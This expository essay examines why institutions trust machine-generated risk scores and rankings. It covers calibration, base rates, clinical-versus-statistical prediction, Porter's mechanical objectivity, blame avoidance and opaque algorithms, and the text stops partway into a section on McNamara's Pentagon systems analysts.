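# Why institutions trust numbers produced by machines, whether or not they are accurate

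## What it means for a machine's number to have authority

A quantified machine assessment is a number, rating or probability about a person, place or event that a computer produces and an institution uses in a decision. Examples include credit scores, hospitals' estimates of a patient's risk of heart disease, and the risk labels that judges see before setting bail. Institutions often act on such figures without knowing how accurate they are, and historians, sociologists, psychologists and economists have tried to explain why. Much of their evidence is older than the AI systems that now produce these figures, so it is an open question whether the new figures will have the same credibility as the old ones.

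In a hypothetical case, a judge has a few minutes to decide whether a man arrested last night goes home or stays in jail until he can post bail. The judge's screen shows "high risk, 14 points". The man got seven points for already having a case pending, two for a missed court date, two for past misdemeanour convictions, two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and one because nobody could verify that he has a means of support. With proof of an income he would have scored 13, and the screen would have shown "moderate risk". McKay (2025) reproduces this checklist in *Who decides*. It comes from Kentucky, where judges heard only the word "high", by telephone, and never the points.

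### Following a number and being right

Institutional authority is the weight an assessment carries in an organisation's decisions. It can be measured by how often officials follow the assessment and how hard they find it to overrule, and most of the evidence is in the organisation's own decision log. For a tool that rates defendants' risk, one would check how many of the defendants marked low risk judges released, and whether judges who departed from the tool had to justify it in writing to a superior. In Kentucky, Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, judges only had to say a few words to an officer on the phone.

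Accuracy is how closely assessments match what turns out to be true. The decision log doesn't record this, so someone has to wait, find out which defendants came to court and which committed new offences, and compare those outcomes with the assessments.

Both measurements can mislead. A judge who would have released exactly the same people without any tool appears in the log as perfectly obedient, so a high rate of following may show only agreement. Measuring authority requires knowing what the same officials do when the number is missing or different. Accuracy is hard to measure because some outcomes are never observed. As McKay points out, a mistake becomes visible only after a lenient choice. Nobody learns whether a man held in jail would have turned up for trial. If judges regularly jail the people whom a tool labels high risk, the cases that could have proved the label wrong never arise,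 and the tool can stay in use for years without anyone being able to count its false alarms.

### What the number has to match

When the output is a probability, one part of accuracy is calibration, which can be checked by counting how often the predicted events happen. Of events given a 70% probability, about 70% should happen. Suppose a tool gives 70% for 100 cases and the event happens in 50 of them. The tool overstates the risk by 20 points, and an official who acts on anything above 60% has acted 100 times where the true rate called for leaving the case alone. No single forecast was plainly wrong, since a 70% chance is compatible with either outcome. Officials handle cases one at a time, but the error is visible only across the whole batch.

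A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on the records of two million British patients. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a formula scores a random patient who falls ill above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The two formulas ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

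A tool can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart, as when it gives every patient the average rate for the population. Studies of medical prediction report how well a tool ranks patients much more often than they report its calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learning models in heart surgery, finds that studies of these models leave out calibration more often than any other measure.

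Reliability is agreement between raters or between repeated measurements. Two officers who fill in the bail checklist for the same man and both arrive at 14 are reliable. A fixed formula is reliable almost by construction, because the same inputs always give the same output, and people can easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. Validity is whether the measure captures what its makers want to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. Designers who want to predict reoffending usually train their models on re-arrest, because the records they have are of arrests. But in the United States, arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates, so a model may predict re-arrest well, and even be perfectly calibrated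 for it, but predict crime badly.

In some decisions, there may be no fact that a percentage could get right or wrong. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) describe a physician who is unsure whether to document possible domestic abuse. Part of the uncertainty is about how to interpret the situation and what the patient's safety requires, and more data would not remove that part. A system could still display "70%" for this case, and it would look the same as the 70% it displays for a bacterial infection.

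### Why "high risk" can mean 7.5%

How far to believe a flag also depends on how common the flagged thing is. A tool might catch 80% of true cases and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. If 100 of 10,000 people (1%) are true cases, it produces 80 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only about 7.5% of the people it flags are true cases. If 20% are true cases, it produces 1,600 correct flags and 800 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags are correct, though the label on the screen is the same.

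Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the relation in one formula. Let b be the base rate, meaning how common true cases are, and let L be the likelihood ratio, the rate at which the tool flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags the rest (here 80% over 10%, or 8). Then:

share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + (1 − b) / (b × L))

At a base rate b of 1%, the likelihood ratio L would have to reach 99 for half the flags to be right. Pollanen studies the American tools that warn judges of violent re-arrest before trial. There the base rate is typically 2% to 5% and the tools reach ratios of roughly 2 to 6, but at a base rate of 3%, a flag needs a ratio of 32 to have an even chance of being right. Recalibrating the scores does not help the tools reach that ratio, because it changes the figures but leaves people in the same order. It could make the figure accurate,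 so that the judge reads "about 10%" where the screen now shows "high risk". Pollanen proposes something similar, a printed notice beside the label saying that the flag is correct about one time in nine.

*The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of tools in actual use, finds the same pattern. It pooled seven samples for Static-99R, a widely used instrument for predicting sexual reoffending, and estimated that the tool correctly flags 46% of people who reoffend and wrongly flags 14% of those who don't. At those rates, about 6% of the people flagged would reoffend in a population where 2% do, as in one set of German statistics, and 33% would where 13% do, as in an Australian group of high-risk offenders with mental disorders. The paper also cites research in which professional judges overestimated the risk even when they were given the recidivism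 rates.

A flag is still useful. In the worked example, a flagged person is over seven times as likely as the average person to be a true case. That is a good reason to read the file again but a much weaker reason to keep someone in jail, and an official cannot tell from the words "high risk" whether the flag justifies detention or only a second look.

### A claim that can fail

The hypothesis is that the authority of a machine's assessment within an institution depends heavily on its form and on who stands behind it, and only weakly on its accuracy. One proposed source of this authority is what the historian Theodore Porter calls mechanical objectivity, the credibility that comes from following fixed rules instead of personal judgement. As stated, the hypothesis is loose enough to fit almost any evidence, but four observations would support it, and their absence would count against it.

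Officials follow wrong outputs about as often as right ones, which suggests that they don't weigh the number as one piece of evidence. If they did, they would reject it more often when it was wrong, because other facts in the file would contradict it more often. This reasoning applies only where the file contains such facts. An official who can't tell good outputs from bad ones, but knows the tool is more accurate than guessing, is right to follow it every time.

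A number with authority changes decisions even when it adds no information. This is hard to establish, because a score that combines ten facts may be useful even to someone who has read all ten. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the official already had the score. Kentucky came close to such a test in 2011, when a new law attached a recommendation to risk levels that most judges were already using.

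A machine's number can keep its authority after its errors become known. Whether that is reasonable depends on how accurate the alternative is. If a tool is wrong in 30% of cases and the staff are wrong in 40%, it is sensible to keep the tool. Continued use suggests a reason other than accuracy when nobody has compared the two, or when a comparison has shown the tool to be less accurate.

People ignore accurate numbers that lack institutional backing. If accuracy alone earned authority, a forecaster with a good record and no rank would gain followers as the record grew, and a formula that outperformed the staff would spread from office to office. The other three observations concern doubtful numbers, and without this one about accurate numbers, the claim would amount to a complaint that people are gullible.

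### The case that the trust is deserved

The rival view is that institutions follow numbers because numbers usually beat unaided judgement, and one of the most consistent bodies of research in psychology supports it. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert judges a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count about 20 comparisons from that time, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them. By 1996 they had 136 studies, on subjects from parole violation to business bankruptcy. The formula was more accurate in 64, the expert in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64, although the experts had extra information in most of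 the studies. Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate when the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. Grove, Zald and colleagues give the full account of that meta-analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. A later meta-analysis of 31 direct comparisons and 45,673 judgements about criminal reoffending, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, also favoured the tools.

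Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the rules of the contest between expert judgment and statistical prediction almost determine the result. The contest gives both sides a fixed list of facts and scores them on their average over many cases. Everyone with the same facts must then get the same prediction, p. If a share q of them turn out to be true cases, and the penalty for each prediction is its squared distance from the outcome, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best prediction is therefore the group's rate, and a table of past rates comes close to it if the future resembles the past.

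Meehl accepted that experts can notice facts that a statistical table leaves out. He gave the best-known example, in which a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, so any human observer would disregard the table. Meehl asked only that somebody count how often experts are right when they think they have noticed such an exception. Researchers have since studied this among staff who may change an offender's computed risk level by hand. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found that staff do so frequently, and that among the offenders whose level they changed, the AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy, fell from 0.674 to 0.593. This suggests that most of the exceptions staff thought they had noticed were not real.

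This is strong evidence for tested formulas when they are applied to questions with a few possible answers, in a population like the one that supplied the data. It does not extend to every number a computer produces. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay in use unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. An institution that followed numbers for Meehl's reason would therefore keep checking their accuracy.

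The same literature also poses a problem for the rival view. Grove and Meehl complained that after 66 years of findings in the formulas' favour, most professionals still made their predictions by subjective judgement. If accuracy were enough to give a number authority, the formulas should have replaced that judgement long before. Professionals may have neglected them because accurate numbers need an institution behind them. They could also dislike formulas however good they are, in which case numbers have less authority of their own than the suspicion about institutions assumes.

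## Why institutions adopt numbers: the sociology of quantification

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued 2020), Theodore Porter argues that quantitative rigour arises from political and social pressure. A profession can rely on its own judgement if outsiders trust it, but otherwise it has to show its calculations. If Porter is right, many doctors and psychologists could neglect the formulas for so long because nobody had the power to impose them, and the evidence had little to do with it.

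Sociologists were late to study quantification. In *The Sociology of Quantification*, Berman and Hirschman (2018) note that Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens were still complaining in 2008 that their colleagues neglected the subject, but that this has clearly changed. There are now several explanations of why institutions want numbers, and they differ on when an official will act on a number.

### Distrust and the appeal of rules

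Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective" rather than "true", so objective knowledge is knowledge that does not depend on who produced it. People who know each other well can settle questions through skill, negotiation and trust, but an official who answers to strangers cannot rely on these as easily. If she says that in her judgement this valley should get the dam, people in the next valley will suspect favouritism. If she can show that a fixed procedure chose the valley, and that anyone else following it would have made the same choice, they have less reason to complain. Porter calls this exchange of discretion for credibility mechanical objectivity.

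Income tax is Porter's plainest example. Nobody has found a formula for the amount each person ought to pay. Porter grants that "accountant-kings", free to tell every citizen what to contribute, might do better than the rules. But citizens would soon suspect them of abusing their power, so tax authorities issue volumes of regulations instead. People put up with a method that may be less accurate because it leaves the tax officer little room for favours.

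It follows that decision-makers should rely on numbers when they are politically weak and face suspicious outsiders, and on personal judgement when they form a secure elite. Medicine shows both patterns. Doctors kept the right to diagnose by personal judgement, while regulators were strong enough to demand objective measures for new drugs, as a review of Porter's book on the blog Surfing Complexity points out. Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar phenomena, was one of the first branches of psychology to adopt formal statistical tests. Its claims were so suspect that it needed any sign of objectivity it could get. High-energy physicists, by contrast, depend heavily on knowing which colleagues to believe, as Jerome Ravetz stresses in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), his review of the book.

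### The actuaries who kept their judgement

A life insurer collects premiums for decades before it pays most of its claims, so it can have plenty of cash and still be insolvent. To find out whether it is solvent, an actuary has to estimate how long its customers will live and how much interest it will earn. Small changes in these assumptions matter a great deal. To pay £1,000 in 30 years, a company needs £308 today if its money earns 4% a year, and £412 if it earns 3%.

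In Britain in the 1840s, insurance companies came and went quickly. In 1845 promoters provisionally registered 47 companies to sell life insurance, and by 1887 none existed, according to the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004). Charles Dickens put a fraudulent insurer, the Anglo-Bengalee Disinterested Loan and Life Assurance Company, into *Martin Chuzzlewit*. In 1853 a parliamentary select committee took evidence on how the government could tell sound companies from unsound ones.

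The experienced actuaries told the committee that no objective procedure would work, and that if the state imposed one method of calculation on everybody, the result might be "uniform errors". This was a serious argument, since a bad assumption written into law could ruin every company rather than just the one that made it. Charles Ansell, who had testified to another committee a decade earlier, feared that the post of government actuary would go to some brilliant mathematician fresh from university who had never set a premium. Ravetz adds that the profession also warned that too much openness might needlessly alarm the public. The statistician William Farr assured the committee that actuaries were gentlemen, and the actuary Samuel Ingall, asked about the accuracy of companies' financial reports, replied, "I think the best security is the character of the parties giving them."

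The actuaries largely got their way. Parliament acted only after the Albert, a large life insurer, collapsed in 1869, and the Life Assurance Companies Act of 1870 left the calculations to them. New companies had to deposit £20,000, and all companies had to publish accounts and have an actuary examine their finances at intervals. The actuary could choose the mortality table and interest rate but had to disclose them. Booth (2007), in *'Freedom with Publicity'*, finds that this liberal framework had wide support, especially from actuaries, and broke down only from 1946.

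Porter takes the episode as the success of a profession that could still ask for trust, but Booth thinks the framework probably kept new companies out, particularly mutual ones, which belong to their policyholders. Rawlings's *A Sacred Trust for the Future* (2018) traces the legislation up to 1870 to fierce divisions within the insurance industry. The established offices had a commercial reason to like a law that interfered little with their own methods and made business harder for newcomers, so the actuaries' good name was probably only part of what saved them. The reformers also included an actuary, Thomas Rowe Edmonds, who wanted insurers to publish the data behind their mortality tables, which the insurers resisted.

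Ingall's answer also shows that judgement can have authority for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When the committee asked whether the reports were right, he described the sort of people who wrote them.

American accountants made a similar case in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders argued that figures alone are never informative enough and often mislead, and that investors should rely on professional judgement instead. Federal regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts without standard categories, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Porter notes that experts know perfectly legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. The accountant Walter Wilcox warned in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". The standard figures survived because regulators wanted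 uniformity, even though uniform figures can still mislead.

### The engineers who had to show their sums

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and waterways. In the early twentieth century, the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not look closely at its calculations. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded its costs before Congress would authorise the project. Within a few years, similar rules covered navigation and irrigation.

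The legal requirement changed little at first. Officials had to explain their methods mainly because opponents attacked the results. Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism, and they argued that the Corps had exaggerated the benefits by ignoring how demand for power varies over the day. Railways made similar arguments about canals. Their representatives came to congressional hearings that had been friendly and made the Corps explain how it took samples, forecast freight, estimated savings over other kinds of transport and chose interest rates.

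The interest rate alone could decide a project. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and yields benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. At an interest rate of 3%, those benefits are worth about $12.9 million today, so the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.29 and the dam passes. At 5%, they are worth about $9.1 million, so the ratio is 0.91 and the dam fails. The opponents won few of these fights, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

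The Corps had worse fights with other agencies. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the dry western states, and the Kings River in California was suitable for both irrigation and flood control. A presidential directive said that the balance between the two kinds of benefit would decide which agency got the job, but the two agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. Farmers took sides too, because the Bureau's irrigation water came with a limit of 160 acres per owner, which large landowners wanted to avoid. By 1940, Porter writes, the process was completely out of control, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. The Corps eventually built the dam.

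After this, officials looked for a method that all agencies would share. The Bureau of the Budget supervised the work, the courts later joined in, and agencies recruited academic economists to apply the rules. Livingstone's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* quotes Porter, who attributes the rise of cost-benefit analysis to "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust", not to the ambition of experts. The economists had influence only as long as they seemed to have no opinions of their own. Showing that an economist had acted "arbitrarily or creatively" was a damning criticism.

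When two agencies adopt the same method, their figures stop contradicting each other, even if the method is wrong. Later evidence on public works suggests that institutions can agree on figures that are far from accurate. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs had exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten, by 28% on average. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years, but governments kept using them to choose projects.

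### Putting unlike things on one scale

Before anyone can calculate a benefit-cost ratio for a dam, somebody has to express drowned farmland, prevented floods and cheaper electricity in the same unit. In 1998 Espeland and Stevens called this commensuration. It turns differences of kind into differences of amount, and it lets people who could never visit every valley make a decision. It also discards most of what the people in each valley know. James March and Herbert Simon had described a similar loss, which they called uncertainty absorption, in their 1958 book *Organizations*. A clerk draws a conclusion from messy evidence and passes on only the conclusion, so the people who receive it don't see the clerk's doubts.

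The best case for the theory, described in Espeland's *The Struggle for Water*, is one where people refused to put a price on their land. In the 1970s the Bureau of Reclamation planned Orme Dam in central Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Yavapai community's Fort McDowell reservation. The government offered money for the land, but in 1976 the residents voted against selling. Many of them held that the land was part of who they were and could have no price. The Bureau's planners could dispute a low estimate, but they had much more trouble with people who denied that any amount was relevant, and in 1981 the government chose a different plan.

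If commensuration, the measurement of unlike things on a common scale, explains the authority of numbers, officials should rely on a number most when they have many unlike cases to compare from far away. Critics who reject the scale should also threaten that authority more than critics who correct an error in the figure, since correcting the error means accepting the scale. In their 2008 article, however, Espeland and Stevens list accuracy as one source of a number's authority, along with its usefulness in solving problems, the long association of numbers with rationality, and the way numbers link users who have all invested in them.

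### What the law schools did

People change their behaviour when they know an institution is measuring them, which sociologists call reactivity. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. In the 2000s the formula gave 40% of the weight to surveys of reputation, 25% to the selectivity of admissions, 20% to graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam, and 15% to resources such as spending per student. Most of the staff were critical of these methods, but *Rating the Rankings*, in *Contexts*, describes reactions to a change in rank that ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings.

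Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) describes how law schools changed their behaviour in response to rankings. Schools moved scholarship money away from poor students and towards applicants with high admission test scores. Some shrank the first-year class, or steered weaker applicants into part-time programmes whose scores did not then count. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs in time for the employment survey, and many sent glossy brochures to the people who voted on reputation. The pair interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members for their research. The ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports their finding, in another article, that most schools had strategies for manipulating their rank and many were spending heavily to compete with one another. *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*,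 the AAUP's review of their book *Engines of Anxiety*, calls the picture fairly grim.

Schools can game a ranking, but a ranking can also make itself come true. Few deans know much about 180 other schools, so when a survey asks them to grade those schools, they are likely to fall back on last year's rank. Their grades then feed into the reputation score used to produce the next ranking. Applicants also rely on rank. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* treats it as a signal and documents its effects on the admissions decisions of students and schools. A school that falls for no good reason may then attract weaker students and deserve its new place, so a later check would find the ranking accurate even though it was wrong when published.

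A dean who considers the ranking worthless still has to act on it as long as applicants, employers and alumni do. Porter describes institutions that choose numbers to answer their critics, but this number came from outside the schools and they could not get rid of it. In November 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop sending data to *U.S. News*, and dozens of others followed. The magazine changed its formula, relied on public data and ranked them anyway.

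This case is strong partly because the magazine has a near-monopoly on ranking law schools. Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank by different methods. A business school that drops in one ranking can often point to another, so it faces less pressure. Studies of a single dominant ranking will therefore tend to overstate the effects of rankings in general.

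### Information for show

Other sociologists doubt that institutions use most of their numbers at all. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations collect a great deal of information that has little to do with their decisions. They gather some of it after the decision is effectively made, ignore much of what they asked for, and then complain that they need more. This is partly because the people who ask for a report seldom pay for it, and partly because a manager who is criticised afterwards would rather have an unnecessary report than lack a necessary one. But Feldman and March put most weight on appearances. Modern societies expect intelligent people to base decisions on information, so asking for it is a way to look intelligent.

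Feldman later studied policy analysts at the US Department of Energy, who mostly knew that policymakers often did not use the papers they wrote. A theory based on such offices implies that staff will request numbers, print them and mention them in meetings, but make roughly the same decisions as they would have without them, so the numbers' accuracy matters little.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt procedures that the society around them regards as rational because this brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money and helps them survive. When a worker falls ill, for example, it matters more that the company calls a doctor who uses accepted procedures than that the treatment works. Since the procedures may interfere with the real work, managers keep the two separate and avoid inspecting the results too closely. Schools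 were their favourite example. School systems are strict about who counts as a qualified teacher or a third-grade pupil, but seldom check what happens in the classroom.

In 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied American cities that adopted civil service examinations between 1880 and 1935. Early adopters had characteristics that gave them a practical reason for reform. Among later adopters, a city's characteristics no longer predicted adoption, which suggests that by then the examinations were expected of any respectable city. If risk scores spread in the same way, the first agencies to buy one might have good reasons that later buyers of the same software lack.

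Christina Boswell distinguishes two ways organisations use research for display in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. An organisation may use research to legitimise itself, in which case it cares that the research unit exists and has good credentials, and much less about the findings. It may also use research to substantiate a position it already holds in a dispute, and then the content matters, because officials look for findings that agree with them. A score used to legitimise an organisation can sit unread in the file. When officials use a score to substantiate a position, they will quote it if it helps their case and leave it out if it does not, so a sample of the documents that cite it would greatly exaggerate how often they followed it.

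### Cover against blame

Officials also have to think about what will happen if a decision goes wrong. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how politicians and civil servants arrange their work to avoid blame. Some try to shape how events are presented, some hand risky tasks to other bodies, and some choose ways of working that leave nobody in particular at fault. One of these ways of working, which Hood calls "protocolization", replaces judgement with set procedures so that officials can say afterwards that they followed the rules. The premise is that people notice losses more than gains, so a disaster harms an official more than a quiet success helps.

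Suppose a caseworker believes that the chance of a disaster is 5% if she follows a score and 4% if she overrules it. Overruling is better for the public. But if she overrules the score and a disaster happens, she takes the blame alone, and she puts the damage to her career at 100. If she follows it, she shares the blame with the agency, the software company and the minister who approved it, and the damage is 10. Her expected loss is 0.5 if she follows the score and 4 if she overrules it, so she follows it. With these penalties, overruling is in her interest only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 90%.

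This also skews errors in one direction. As McKay pointed out about bail, a mistake becomes visible only after a lenient choice, so a "high risk" score will be very hard to overrule. An official who detains someone despite a "low risk" score risks almost nothing. But a "low risk" score should make a nervous official more willing to release someone, because it helps protect the official from blame. Economists have since tried to measure this effect among American judges.

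The weak point in Hood's theory is that a number protects officials from blame only if other people think well of it. A score that newspapers have already ridiculed will not protect them. The number does not need to be accurate, but officials' superiors need to think that relying on it was reasonable.

### Telling the accounts apart

These explanations overlap so much that almost any story about a number fits two or three of them. They are more useful if we ask what each implies about cases where an official would be tempted to ignore the number.

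| Account | Why officials want a number | When they should act on it | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | Outsiders distrust their judgement | When rivals can challenge the decision | Proof that someone bent the rules |
| Espeland and Stevens | They must compare unlike cases | When cases are many and far away | People who refuse the scale, or a competing scale |
| Feldman and March; Meyer and Rowan | They want to look competent and modern | Seldom, since display is enough | A change of fashion |
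| Boswell, on substantiating | They want to win a dispute | When it agrees with them | A better-credentialled opposing figure |
| Hood | They fear blame | When overruling would expose them | A public scandal about the number |

These explanations predict different responses to public proof of error. Suppose a newspaper shows that a risk score is wrong half the time. If officials use the score to avoid blame, as Hood argues, they should drop it quickly, because it no longer protects them. On Porter's account, they might keep it, provided that nobody had tampered with the procedure and the public distrusted the officials' own judgment more than the score. Officials who wanted the score for display would replace it with one from a more respectable supplier.

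Whether officials consult a number in private also helps distinguish between the explanations. An official who consults it when nobody will ever know probably thinks it contains information, which fits the rival view from Meehl's side of the argument. If officials use numbers to satisfy an audience, they should ignore them in private, or at least look at them less often. Field studies rarely observe officials in private, so historians have little evidence on this question and experiments are more useful.

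The theories disagree partly because they explain different moments. Porter's cases are mostly about why an agency adopts a method, Meyer and Rowan explain why it spreads to agencies that did not need it, and Hood best explains why an individual goes along with a doubtful score. *What's New with Numbers?*, Mennicken and Espeland's 2019 review of the field, warns against single theories of quantification and recommends following numbers from one setting to another. That seems right, though it makes the theories harder to refute. If distrust explains adoption and blame explains compliance, a researcher who finds an office that adopted a score and ignored it can always say that the blame was missing.

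### Numbers in the hands of critics

Numbers often help an institution's critics, though the sociologists' accounts can leave the impression that they mainly help the people in charge. The utilities and railways that attacked the Corps used its own cost-benefit standard against it. They could not have done this if the Corps had only asked people to trust its engineers, because they would have had nothing to check.

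Ida B. Wells, the Black American journalist who campaigned against lynching, based *The Red Record* (1895) on counts published by the white-owned *Chicago Tribune* so that nobody could accuse her of exaggeration. Porter's theory fits her case well, since she faced an audience that would not take her word. Her figures, which were persuasive because they were true, are harder to reconcile with the idea that numbers are a tool of officials.

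But institutions sometimes ignore accurate figures. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin collected data in the early 1990s suggesting that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. The hospital continued the operations until 1995. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one had died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. Bolsin's evidence was good, but he lacked the rank to make senior colleagues act on it. After the inquiry, the state backed a similar comparison of death rates, which became very hard to ignore.

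The selection of cases is a more general problem. Historians find numbers in the archives when people fought about them, and a measure that works for a century without dispute leaves little trace. Actuaries defended their mortality tables, but insurers that used bad ones sometimes went bankrupt, which gave the industry a reason besides appearances to improve them. When an institution soon suffers from errors in the numbers it uses, accuracy probably matters more than Porter's cases suggest. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices seldom suffer in this way, and most of the sociologists' evidence comes from places like these. Porter himself says that social scientists had good scientific reasons for turning to statistics, and that quantification is neither evil nor false.

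### Rules that nobody can inspect

Sociologists who study algorithms have found many of the same patterns. Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020) compares newsrooms in New York and Paris that used the same kind of software to count readers' clicks. The American journalists mostly ignored the figures and left them to editors, while the French journalists followed them anxiously but also criticised them. Since both newsrooms had the same kind of figures, accuracy cannot explain the difference. In an earlier article, *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), Christin found that staff in American criminal courts often resisted risk scores by dragging their feet, gaming the tools or openly criticising them, as Meyer and Rowan would expect of a procedure adopted to satisfy outsiders.

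In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy add a source of authority that older theories leave out. They describe an economy in which companies and governments constantly rank people by data on their own behaviour. A credit score looks earned, so a low one feels deserved, and the person may blame themselves before questioning the formula.

Porter's theory fits the new scores less well. Mechanical objectivity combines two properties that used to occur together. The person using the number cannot change it, and anyone who doubts it can look up the rule. Kentucky's bail checklist has both, because a lawyer can add up the 14 points by hand. With many machine scores, the user still cannot change the number, but doubters can no longer look up the rule, either because a company treats the formula as a trade secret or because a model with millions of parameters has no rule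 that a person could read.

Scores seem to have authority even when the rules behind them are secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a risk score from a company that would not reveal how it weighted its factors. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score must not be decisive, but it did not require the company to disclose the formula. Apparently it was enough that the number did not come from the judge. One case in one state proves little about institutions in general, but it suggests that Porter's officials gained more from appearing impersonal than from letting people check their work.

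Systems built on language models weaken the claim to impersonality as well. A checklist gives the same total to every clerk, but a language model's estimate of the probability that a claim is fraudulent may change when the clerk words the request differently. An official who dislikes the first answer can therefore ask again and keep only the answer that suits him. In Porter's terms, this discretion ought to destroy the number's credibility if outsiders can find out about it, as they could from a log of every request.

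These systems also make commensuration easier. The Corps argued in public for years over how to put farmland and floods on one scale, and the argument exposed its assumptions. A model can immediately put a percentage on almost anything, including a doctor's doubts about possible domestic abuse, an example that Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues discussed in 2025. A thick statistical report used to be impressive partly because someone had gone to the trouble of producing it. If anybody can generate one in a minute, it could become weaker evidence of competence.

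Some of the old ways of challenging a number still work on a model nobody can read, because people made choices in building it and can be made to explain them. The railways could ask the Corps which interest rate it had used, and why, without understanding hydraulic engineering. Critics of a risk score can likewise ask which outcome the designers chose to predict, whose records they trained it on, and who set the threshold for "high" risk.

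## The Whiz Kids and systems analysis at the Pentagon, 1961 to 1969

Between 1961 and 1968 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, overruled generals and admirals on bombers, missiles and fighter aircraft using calculations by a small civilian staff. The Corps of Engineers had adopted numbers because outsiders could attack its judgement, but McNamara had the law and the President behind him. He used numbers against his own subordinates, who knew far more about war than his analysts did. His calculations may have been influential because they were good or because he controlled the money. The clearest evidence on this comes from 1969, when a new Secretary kept the analysts but took away most of their power.

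### Two groups with one nickname

Popular accounts often merge two groups called the Whiz Kids. The original group was ten officers from the Army Air Forces' Office of Statistical Control, which kept track of aircraft, crews and spare parts during the Second World War. Their leader, Charles "Tex" Thornton, offered the ten as a package to Henry Ford II, whose car company was losing money and had little information about its costs, and Ford hired them in 1946. McNamara was one of them. He became president of the company in November 1960 and left for the Pentagon within weeks.

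The Pentagon's Whiz Kids were mostly young economists, many from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics division, became the Pentagon's comptroller, in charge of its budget. Alain Enthoven, who was 30 when he arrived, worked under Hitch and from 1965 headed a separate Systems Analysis office. McNamara was the only one who had also belonged to the earlier group of Whiz Kids at Ford.

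A manager who doubted the Ford statisticians' figures could go and look at what they had counted. Nobody could check the RAND analysts' figures this way, because the analysts compared unbuilt forces in hypothetical wars. They used systems analysis, which compares military programmes by cost and effectiveness. According to Hammond's *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration*, few of its techniques were new, and RAND had been teaching them to senior officers in short courses since the 1950s.

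### How many warheads are enough

The analysts' best-known calculation set a limit on nuclear weapons. It began with an objective McNamara called assured destruction, which meant that the United States should still be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a society after a Soviet surprise attack. In a 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy, which the Natural Resources Defense Council quotes in its study of the American nuclear war plan, McNamara suggested that killing 25% of the population and destroying two-thirds of industry would be enough, but admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was enough.

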